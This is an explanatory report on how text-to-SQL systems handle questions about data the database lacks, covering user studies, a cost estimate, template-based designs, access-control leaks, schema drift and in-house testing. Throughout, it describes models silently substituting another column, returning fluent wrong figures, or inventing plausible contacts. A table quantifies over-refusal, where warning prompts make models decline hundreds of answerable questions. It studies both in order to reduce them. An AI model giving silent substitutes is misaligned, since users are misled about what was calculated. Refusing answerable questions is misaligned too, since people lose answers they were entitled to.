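In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 12 BIRD questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Half used a commercial text-to-SQL tool based on GPT-4o, and half wrote their queries by hand. The tool's users could read and edit the SQL before submitting an answer.

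They still submitted 65 wrong answers out of 120. In 34 of these, the query ran and returned a plausible result. Another 11 came from one person whose system kept timing out. When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten submitted a query that also counted people with the surname Adams. The query returned 39 instead of 21, and nothing on the screen indicated a problem.

People who wrote their own SQL also made silent errors, in 26 of their 43 wrong answers, so the study doesn't show that the tool makes such errors more likely. Being able to read SQL was still not enough to catch them all. Participants' positive remarks while working didn't reliably predict whether their answers were right.

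All 12 questions in the study had an answer, and each came with a hint naming the columns to use, so nobody had to notice that a column was missing. The study counted only submitted answers, so it doesn't show how many wrong queries people caught before submitting. Ipeirotis and Zheng don't establish how well people who don't know SQL would do.

The best evidence on people who can't check how an answer was produced comes from a study of general reasoning. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania, in which a total of 1,372 people solved short puzzles that each had an obvious but wrong answer. In the first experiment, some participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others.

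People solved 45.8% of the puzzles correctly without a chatbot, and 31.5% when they had access to a chatbot that was wrong. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without help. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

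In the second experiment, people with a 30-second limit followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without a limit. This result doesn't support the claim, in an article on the Bulgarian business site Investor.bg, that people accept AI answers more readily when they are short of time.

In the third experiment, immediate feedback and small payments for correct answers raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, but people still followed the wrong advice more than half of the time. The shop manager would rarely get such feedback, since nobody tells her after each question whether the figure was right.

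The result could be stronger or weaker for database questions than for these puzzles. Anyone who knows basic arithmetic can check a puzzle, while the manager can't work out the average refund from the number on her screen. But she knows her business well enough to question an absurd figure, such as an average refund of €4,000. She probably wouldn't notice if the number were the average value of cancelled orders instead.

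Describing the query in ordinary language may help. *SQLucid* (2024) presents a system that does this and links the description to the data. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, 30 people who tried it completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% with two older systems. They also cite a study by Ning and colleagues in which three other interfaces of this kind did not significantly improve accuracy over editing the SQL directly.

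A description such as "average value of orders with the status 'cancelled'" would at least give the manager a chance to notice the substitution. It would help less with mistakes that depend on how the data is stored. *SQLucid* reports that its first author tried 100 tasks with the system and that five failed because of misunderstandings, including a filter for "French" in a column that holds "France".

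### What happens in 1,000 questions

A rough calculation shows what these problems could mean for a company. Let s be the share of questions that ask for missing data, d the share of those gaps that the model notices, and r the share of answerable questions for which it withholds a query. For every 1,000 questions:

silent wrong answers = 1,000 × s × (1 − d) × 0.87

false refusals = 1,000 × (1 − s) × r

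The factor 0.87 allows for queries that fail with a visible error. It comes from the test by Mishra and colleagues, in which 165 of the 190 unsuccessful queries ran without an error when the model had a full description of the schema. Those questions were all answerable, so the factor is only a guess for questions about missing data. The values of d and r are the rates that Lin and colleagues measured on PremiseSQL.

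Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions (5%) ask for missing data. With the plain prompt, the average model misses 68.1% of these, or about 34. If 87% of those misses produce silent wrong answers, users receive about 30 of them. The model also withholds a query for 1.2% of the 950 answerable questions, or about 11. The table repeats the calculation for other systems and for a case where 20% of questions ask for missing data.

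| System | Silent wrong answers (5% missing) | False refusals (5% missing) | Silent wrong answers (20% missing) | False refusals (20% missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average model, plain prompt | 30 | 11 | 118 | 10 |
| Average model, warning prompt | 14 | 92 | 57 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, warning prompt | 13 | 5 | 51 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, warning prompt | 4 | 518 | 18 | 436 |

When 5% of questions ask for missing data, adding the warning to the average model prevents 16 silent wrong answers and causes 81 extra false refusals, about five for each wrong answer prevented. At 20%, it causes only about one for each. A company that doesn't know how often its users ask for missing data can't tell whether a stricter prompt is worth it. The choice of model can matter more than the prompt, since Gemini with a warning gives fewer silent wrong answers and fewer false refusals than the average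 model with a plain prompt.

These detection rates are averages over all of PremiseSQL's flaw types. If all 50 questions explicitly named the missing item, the average model with a warning would detect about 92% of the gaps, and only about 3 silent wrong answers would remain.

Even if a company stopped models from substituting other data for missing data, it would still need to check its figures, because models also get answerable questions wrong. With the plain prompt, models wrote queries that didn't match the reference for about 27% of PremiseSQL's answerable questions, or about 260 of the 950, though some of these mismatches were due to faulty reference queries.

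### What operators do about it

Ipeirotis and Zheng tested a commercial tool, which they refer to by a pseudonym at the vendor's request. The tool checks that each query runs against the schema and blocks those that don't. It doesn't rewrite blocked queries, which avoids the risks of a repair loop, but it would still accept the query on cancelled orders. Every prompt includes 5 to 10 solved examples from Spider and BIRD, so none of the examples show the model how to decline a question.

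FootballDB let users mark a result as right or wrong, and people who knew SQL could correct the query. Fürst and colleagues designed this feature for users who could recognize a faulty query or knew World Cup statistics well enough to spot a wrong result. The feedback gives developers useful data, but it can't warn a user who finds a wrong answer plausible.

Wu describes a much stricter design, built at Apple between 2021 and 2024 for retail sales staff who couldn't read SQL. A language model may influence which question the system answers, but it may not influence the value that the system returns. A request goes through these steps:

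1. The system picks out items such as the product, city and date, and asks the user for any that are missing.
2. Ordinary code compares these items with a pool of a few thousand question templates. For each template, someone who knows the database has already specified the table, columns and calculation.
3. If a template fits, the system restates the question in ordinary language and asks the user to confirm it.
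4. Code turns the confirmed question into SQL, and the database calculates the result.
5. If no template fits, the system offers the nearest questions that it can answer.

Wu calls this "structural abstention", because the system declines when it has no template for a request, without needing to estimate its confidence. In the shop's case, no template would mention refunds. The system might suggest "What was the average value of orders cancelled last month?", and the manager could decide whether that was close enough to her question. If the system matched her question to this template by mistake, she would still see that it referred to cancelled orders before she saw a number.

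The design can also catch requests that look reasonable but have no single correct answer. In one of Wu's examples, a user asks for sales at "premium-tier" and "standard authorized" stores in one city. Some stores belong to both classes, so adding the two totals would count their sales twice. The system asks the user to choose one class, whereas a model writing SQL could return the inflated total.

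Wu acknowledges that a wrong figure can still reach the user in two ways. The user may confirm a question without reading it carefully, which seems likely given how readily people followed the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments. A template may also contain a mistake. If an analyst wrote a "refund" template that averaged cancelled orders, the system would return the wrong figure every time it used that template.

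There is little evidence for the design. Wu publishes no accuracy or usage figures, because the report leaves out company data, and says the central claim is untested. A direct test would put the same questions to this system and to one that writes SQL freely, then count how often users notice a wrong answer, but Wu knows of no such study.

By the end of the period, the team was replacing the template system with an agent that looks up names and dates and then writes its own SQL. The new system gave up the protection that matters most for missing columns. Wu argues that the main principle survived because the database still did the arithmetic, but the database will correctly calculate the average of the wrong column. Wu's own comparison lists "fluent wrong answer" as the way this agent fails.

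The template design is less flexible because people have to add each new kind of question to the pool. Every user also has to confirm a question before getting an answer. Wu recommends the design only where users can't check the query, ask the same kinds of questions repeatedly, and would lose more from a wrong figure than from a refusal. An analyst who can read SQL and is investigating something new would be better off with a model that writes queries freely.

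Wu also suggests using templates for the questions they fit and an agent for the rest. The screen would need to show clearly which of the two produced a figure. According to Wu, the industry has since moved towards a similar idea, the "semantic layer", which is a curated set of business definitions. Software using these definitions either returns a result or reports an error. Wu gives no data on how well these products handle questions outside their definitions.

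### What a useful admission contains

The person who asked needs to know what is missing, what the system can offer instead and whom to ask. For the refund question, a good reply would be:

"I can't calculate the average refund because the tables available to me record orders and their status, but not the amounts refunded. I can show the average value of orders cancelled last month, which may differ from the average refund. The accounts team may have the refund records."

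A model's explanation of what is wrong with a question has to be specific and correct. Sullutrone and colleagues found that on the BIRD-based part of ABISS, models' explanations matched the dataset's stored explanations only 67.5% of the time on average, and missing links between tables were the hardest to explain. A system can reduce the risk of a wrong explanation by having the model list the columns it considered, so that a program can check them against the database catalog.

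When a question asks for data that doesn't exist, the model should offer any alternative under an accurate name, without giving a number for it. For example, if the database has no refund data, the model could offer the "average value of cancelled orders". It shouldn't call this an "estimated refund", because that label would be misleading if someone copied it into a report.

The contact should come from a list that people maintain, such as the recorded owner of each dataset, because a model asked to suggest a contact might invent a plausible department, just as it invents a plausible column. In Wu's examples for other fields, a hospital system could pass the question to an analyst on call, and a finance system could point to an existing report that covers it.

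### Columns the user may not see

A column can exist in the database but be off limits to the person asking. If the system replies "You don't have access to `fraud_investigations`", it reveals that the company investigates fraud and keeps records of it. The leak is worse when the reply concerns a person. "You may not view this employee's disciplinary record" suggests that the employee has one.

The safest approach is to give the model only the tables and columns that the user may see. It then can't mention the others, and it can give the same accurate reply whether an item is hidden or doesn't exist: "I can't find this in the data available to your account. The data team can tell you whether you can get it."

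Because of this vagueness, an employee with a good reason to see the data might assume that it doesn't exist. The system can be more helpful when the data's existence is no secret. For example, everyone knows that a company records salaries, so telling a manager that she needs permission to see them reveals nothing. The company should decide which data the system can acknowledge, since a model has no reliable way to judge.

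If the model has the full schema but the query runs with the user's permissions, the database may reject the query with a message that names a column hidden from the user. The application shouldn't pass that message on. A repair loop also shouldn't treat the rejection as an ordinary error, because the model may then replace the hidden column with one the user can see.

### Columns that have changed

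Many systems give the model a saved description of the schema, which can go out of date. Suppose the shop renames `amount` to `gross_amount`, but the description still lists `amount`. The model writes a sensible query using the name it was given, and the database rejects it. The error looks like one caused by a phantom identifier, so the system should reload the catalog before it tells the manager that the data is missing.

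An outdated description can also cause a false refusal. If the shop starts recording refunds in November, a system with October's schema will keep responding that there is no refund data. SAL, the name checker that Mishra and colleagues built, reads the catalog only at startup, so it would have to restart to recognize a new column.

A change in a column's meaning is harder to detect. Suppose `amount` included tax until June and excludes it from July. The name is the same, so every check passes, but a comparison of spring and autumn sales will be wrong. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* mentions a similar problem, in which two measures look identical but the way they are calculated has changed over time.

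A program can compare the saved description with the live catalog every night and report any difference in names, but it can't detect that `amount` no longer includes tax unless someone writes that down. Whoever changes the calculation should update the column's description and check any approved queries that use it.

### Testing a system on an organisation's own schema

A company can build its own trap and control questions in a few days. The test also avoids a weakness of the public benchmarks, because a model is unlikely to have memorized a private database. For the shop, with the table of campaigns added, the test might include these questions:

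| Question | What it tests | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| What was the average refund last month? | Missing column with a tempting substitute | Explain that refund amounts are missing |
| What was the average order last month? | Control for the refund question | Return the average |
| Which campaign brought in the most orders? | Missing link | Explain that nothing connects orders to campaigns |
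| Which campaign started most recently? | Control for the campaign question | Return the campaign |
| How many orders came from Iceland last month? | Control with no matching rows | Return zero |
| How long after signing up do customers place their first order? | Control that combines two columns | Calculate it from the two dates |

The best unanswerable test questions come from real requests. Analysts will remember questions they had to answer with "we don't record that", and the system's log may contain more. The original wording is worth keeping, even if it is as short as "avg refund sept?". Annotators for the official statistics benchmark noticed that machine-written questions were much wordier than they expected and spelled out every detail of the answer, so a test made only of such questions could be too easy.

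If there are too few real requests, a model can suggest additional questions. Sullutrone and colleagues have released their code for generating questions from any database. Someone who knows the data should then try to answer every trap, as should several models. Any trap that turns out to have an answer can become a control.

The test should run the complete product, including its normal prompt, table retrieval and repair loop, from an ordinary employee's account. Graders should look at what appears on the user's screen and count clear admissions, errors, labelled substitutes and silent substitutes separately. For the controls, they should count false refusals and wrong results.

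Small tests can be falsely reassuring. If a system makes no silent substitutions on 20 traps, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, the upper 95% confidence limit. With none on 60 traps, the limit falls to about 5%. Models can also respond differently to the same question, so it makes sense to ask each question several times. These repeats don't count as additional traps because they show only how consistently the model handles the same gap.

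The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the schema, and keep the expected responses up to date. For example, once the shop starts recording refunds, "What was the average refund last month?" becomes a control for the months the records cover, and a system that still declines to answer it has failed the test.
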